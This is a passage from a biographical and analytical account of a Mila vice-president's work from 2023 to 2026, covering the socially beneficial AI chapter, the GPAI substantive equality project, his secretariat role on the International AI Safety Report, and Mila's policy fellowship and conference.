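It is also unclear who should decide what counts as socially beneficial. Cohen told Lowey that the communities affected by a technology should define its desired impact, and that they are badly served when developers leave them out. Under the chapter's recommendations, governments and experts would make this choice. OBVIA had raised a similar concern about COVI, asking Mila to consult marginalized groups directly.

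The chapter predicts that open data will bring new companies into the market, because a start-up would no longer need to collect everything itself. But large companies could use the same data, and they have more computing power to exploit it. Elsewhere in the book, Crawford writes that a dataset may stay public while a private company owns the valuable model built from it. A licence requiring companies to share what they build might help, but the chapter does not discuss one. It also does not explain how to protect privacy when publishing data about people, which had been one of the hardest problems with COVI.

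Finally, Mila stood to benefit. The chapter presents it as an example of a successful research hub and recommends that governments ask centres of excellence to identify promising fields and help judge grant applications. Mila would be an obvious candidate for both the funding and the advisory role. In May 2023, two months after the launch, Lowey reported that Mila had a three-year, $21 million grant from Quebec, part of which would go to socially beneficial AI. Prud'homme told him the grant would support recruitment, training, research, and the adoption and responsible development of AI. Public funding may still be justified, but a government that followed this advice would need reviewers with no stake in the grants.

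## Vice-president at Mila, to December 2026

Prud'homme became a vice-president of Mila on an unknown date between March 2023, when he was still executive director of AI for Humanity, and April 2024. In February 2024, the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (2024), which advises the provincial government, gave his old title in a list of people its working group on AI governance had consulted. But the consultations may have taken place in 2023, so he may have already left that job by February 2024.

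The wording of his new title has varied. In April 2024, Mila called him vice-president of "Policy, Society and Global Affairs". By October, "Society" had become "Safety", and Mila's *Leadership Team* page used the same wording in July 2025. The programme for a Mila conference in January 2026 omitted "Safety" all three times it gave his title, but his staff profile still included it in November 2026. No source explains the differences.

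The job covers AI governance and policy, learning and literacy, responsible AI, and a portfolio of applied projects that Mila calls "AI for Good". AI for Humanity had already worked on nearly all of this, so he continued with largely the same subjects after his promotion. In its October 2024 profile, Mila described his focus as AI governance, especially in multilateral forums, human rights, and the inclusion of marginalized communities. He had previously advised Freeland on human rights and multilateral relations.

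### The equality project

Prud'homme co-leads a project on diversity and equality for GPAI, which has since become part of the OECD's work on AI. Mila's 2024 profile includes "gender equality" in the project's name, but its current profile uses "substantive equality", meaning equality judged by people's real conditions and outcomes. For example, hiring software that marks down every applicant with a gap in their work history applies the same rule to everyone, but it will reject more women if women more often take time off to raise children.

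GPAI's working group on responsible AI, which Régis had begun co-chairing in 2022, ran the project with support from Mila and CEIMIA, a Montreal centre of expertise on AI. Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, was a delivery partner. More than 200 people from over 50 countries took part in consultations. IT for Change, an Indian non-profit, helped develop the framework for analysing what they said.

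At Mila on 26 November 2024, the partners launched a report, *Towards Substantive Equality in Artificial Intelligence*, and a guide for policymakers. In their announcement, which Research ICT Africa reproduced in *Mila, CEIMIA and GPAI launch report and policy guide on gender equality* (2024), they described the report as the most comprehensive policy report to date on gender equality and diversity in AI.

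IT for Change's *Towards Substantive Equality in Artificial Intelligence* divides the framework into three rights. The right to inclusion means removing the disadvantages that keep groups out, including direct and indirect discrimination. The right to participation addresses a "democratic deficit", since the people AI affects often have little say in it. The right to dignity addresses "misrecognition", in which institutions ignore a group or treat it as inferior.

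Prud'homme explained the recommendations in *AI for everyone? A roadmap to substantive equality in AI ecosystems*, an essay published on the OECD's AI policy site the day after the launch. The OECD's profile of Paola Ricaurte Quijano, an academic who works with digital rights groups, also lists the essay among her publications.

Prud'homme and Ricaurte note that AI systems learn from data about an unequal world and can make its inequalities worse. They think the problem goes beyond data, because disadvantaged groups have also had little part in designing and governing the technology. They want communities to start from their own needs and help develop technology to meet them, which requires more than inviting a few more people to discussions about AI.

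Their example from Mila is Indigenous Pathfinders in AI, a career programme the institute runs with Indspire, a Canadian charity for Indigenous education. It trains Indigenous people to work in AI and bases the training on Indigenous worldviews and values. The aim is for communities to direct AI projects themselves instead of only commenting on other people's. The essay also recommends the Feminist AI Research Network, a group of nearly 100 academics, activists and practitioners who develop data, algorithms and policies to correct harm to women and other marginalized groups.

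For governments, the main recommendations are:

- Fund inclusive design, and train both public institutions and marginalized groups to take part in AI policy.
- Protect the public's right to participate in decisions, along with collective rights over data.
- Allow developers to process special categories of data, which usually means sensitive details such as ethnicity or health.
- Require more openness about algorithms, assess their effects on human rights, and set rules for the AI systems that public bodies buy.
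- Give people legal means to seek redress when an AI system harms or excludes them.

They also favour regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test new products under a regulator's supervision.

The essay gives the communities affected much more say than Prud'homme's 2023 chapter on public investment had done.

The recommendation on sensitive data needs more explanation. A company cannot easily check whether its software treats ethnic groups differently without knowing people's ethnicity, so it has a good reason to collect that information. But the same records could expose people to discrimination if they leaked or someone misused them. The essay does not discuss this trade-off, which is surprising after COVI.

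It also gives no results for the programmes it recommends. Its example for accountability, the Global Index on Responsible AI, compares countries' policies and commitments, so a country might score well on its policies and still enforce them badly. Prud'homme and Ricaurte sensibly concede that no single solution fits everywhere, and that what is realistic depends on a country's laws, money and technical capacity. But governments with few resources must still work out for themselves which recommendations to try first.

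### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, governments at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, agreed to support a shared scientific review of advanced AI, with Bengio as chair. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full one in January 2025. The review covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, and examines the evidence on what they can do, what risks they pose and how people can reduce those risks. It does not recommend specific policies.

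Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists Prud'homme as one of ten people in its secretariat. Eight are from the UK's AI Safety Institute, and the other two, Prud'homme and Jonathan Barry, are from Mila. The writers are listed separately, with Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a German think tank, as lead writer and Sören Mindermann of Mila as scientific lead. The writers and Bengio had full control of the content.

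The secretariat's job was operational support, according to the Office of the Chair's press release for the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The first report was a large project, with 96 expert contributors, reviewers from companies and civil society, and an advisory panel with nominees from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. It is unclear how the secretariat divided the work.

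Bengio soon decided that AI was changing too quickly for one report a year and added shorter updates. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), came out in October 2025. It reported that new training methods had enabled AI systems to reason step by step and work on their own for longer, and examined what this meant for biological risks, cyber security and human oversight. Mila's list of contributors to the update puts Prud'homme last, after Barry and the British secretariat staff, so he was probably in the secretariat again.

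He certainly worked on the second full edition, published in February 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists him with four other Mila employees and nine people from the British institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute. One of the report's core writers, Shalaleh Rismani, was also from Mila and had led its earlier review of psychological harm.

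The 2026 edition is for policymakers who face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may commit to measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm.

This edition is also narrower, concentrating on risks from the most advanced systems, such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of human control. The first report also covered bias, privacy, copyright and damage to the environment. Bengio and colleagues say the change lets their report complement broader assessments, including one by a new UN scientific panel. The safety report now has less in common with Prud'homme's equality project, for which bias is a central concern. Nothing in the contributor lists suggests that he had a say in the change.

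The contributor lists for the two full editions show that Prud'homme was not one of the scientific authors, although his Mila staff profile includes the January 2025 report and the October update under "Publications".

In April 2025, Prud'homme took part in the Singapore Conference on AI, where researchers from different countries tried to agree on priorities for safety research. The resulting Singapore Consensus builds on the January report and divides the research into three areas: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them once they are in use. The conference's page on him lists his position at Mila and his interests but no special role. Mila also lists the Singapore Consensus among his publications, but what he contributed to it is unknown.

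### Changes at Mila in 2025

Bengio stepped down as Mila's scientific director in March 2025 and became its scientific adviser. The new role gave him more time for AI safety research and international policy, according to Mila's *2024-25 Impact Report*. Laurent Charlin, a professor at HEC Montréal who had sat on Mila's scientific council since 2017, became interim scientific director. HEC Montréal announced the appointment on 28 March in *Laurent Charlin appointed Mila Interim Scientific Director* (2025).

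Much of Bengio's safety research moved to LawZero, a non-profit he founded and Mila incubated. LawZero wants to build "non-agentic" AI, which would not pursue goals or take actions on its own. It plans to use this AI to speed up scientific discovery and to supervise the AI agents that many companies are developing. Bengio listed only the Université de Montréal and Mila as his affiliations in the January 2025 safety report, but he had added LawZero by the October update.

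Hugo Larochelle, who had led AI research teams at Google, became the permanent scientific director later that year. He argued in an interview, *Mila's Hugo Larochelle says academia can do what industry won't* (Hemmadi, 2025), that university researchers still had an important role in advancing AI. He wanted computer scientists to work more with people in fields such as ecology and health care. This resembles the case for socially beneficial AI that Prud'homme and his co-authors had made in 2023.

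Valérie Pisano remained chief executive, and Prud'homme kept his post. Mila's funding also continued, and in February 2026 the institute announced $36 million from the Quebec government for research and talent (Mila, 2026).

### The policy fellowship and conference

Mila also started an AI Policy Fellowship, led by Isadora Hellegren with Charlin as AI adviser. It included a week of events at Mila in January 2026. The fellowship falls within the policy and learning work that Prud'homme oversees, but his role in setting it up is not documented.

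The fellows came from many professions and countries. Thirteen of them were due to give short talks at the first Mila AI Policy Conference that week, according to Mila's programme. Helen Hayes, a doctoral candidate at McGill, was to talk about making chatbots safer for young people. Nancy Kimayo, an evaluation specialist for the World Food Programme at a refugee camp in Kenya, had studied how AI could help humanitarian agencies plan for climate shocks. Noah Favel, an adviser on AI to a First Nations leader, proposed a requirement to use Indigenous AI firms for work on Indigenous law.

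Prud'homme was down to open and close the conference and to chair its first panel, on how to connect scientific research with policymaking. His panellists were:

- Elissa Strome, who runs the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy at the research organisation CIFAR
- Karim Bardeesy, parliamentary secretary to the federal industry minister
- Chinasa T. Okolo, an AI policy specialist at the UN who had helped write the first safety report

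Some former colleagues were also on the programme. Anna Jahn, who had directed his policy and learning team, now ran a centre on media, technology and democracy at McGill. Prateek Sibal of UNESCO, who had helped organize the 2022 workshop on *Missing Links*, was to discuss AI in public administration. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, was to give the closing keynote.

One panel discussed treating lived experience as a kind of expertise in policymaking, which is close to the argument of "AI for everyone?". A roundtable before the conference took a wider view of safety than the 2026 report. Its organizers thought AI safety debates concentrated on long-term catastrophes, and wanted to discuss the water and energy that data centres already use. Mila's AI Safety Studio and the fellowship jointly organized another event, on chatbots and mental health.

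### Public comment and outside posts

Prud'homme gave an interview in 2026 to CORIM, Montreal's council on international relations, for a series ahead of that autumn's Quebec election. The interview covered whether Quebec, an early leader in AI, still had a good position in the global race, and what place it should seek in the coming years. CORIM's summary does not include his answers.

Mila's institutional position is easier to find. In *Canada's National AI Strategy*, its response to the federal government's plan in June 2026, Mila welcomed more research chairs and money for AI literacy, Indigenous-led AI and open-source projects in the public interest. It was also pleased that the plan presented several of its programmes as national models and singled out LawZero. Prud'homme works on these subjects, but an official response from an institute that benefits from the plan is a poor guide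 to his personal opinions.

As of December 2026, he is still vice-president of policy, safety and global affairs. Mila's profile, last archived on 7 November, lists him as an expert in the OECD's AI network, the UN's Consultative Network of AI Experts, and UNESCO's AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, which advises countries on applying the agency's recommendation on AI ethics. Responsible AI UK, a British research programme, listed the same three appointments in its biography of him in June. Neither page gives their dates.

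The November profile also lists him on the boards of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, the Observatoire québécois des inégalités (which studies inequality in Quebec) and Legal Aid in Montreal. He already held all three seats in October 2024. The OECD's profile still listed him as vice-president of Legal Aid in May 2026, while Mila's November profile mentions only his board seat. Parts of Mila's text may be out of date, because it still uses the safety report's original name.
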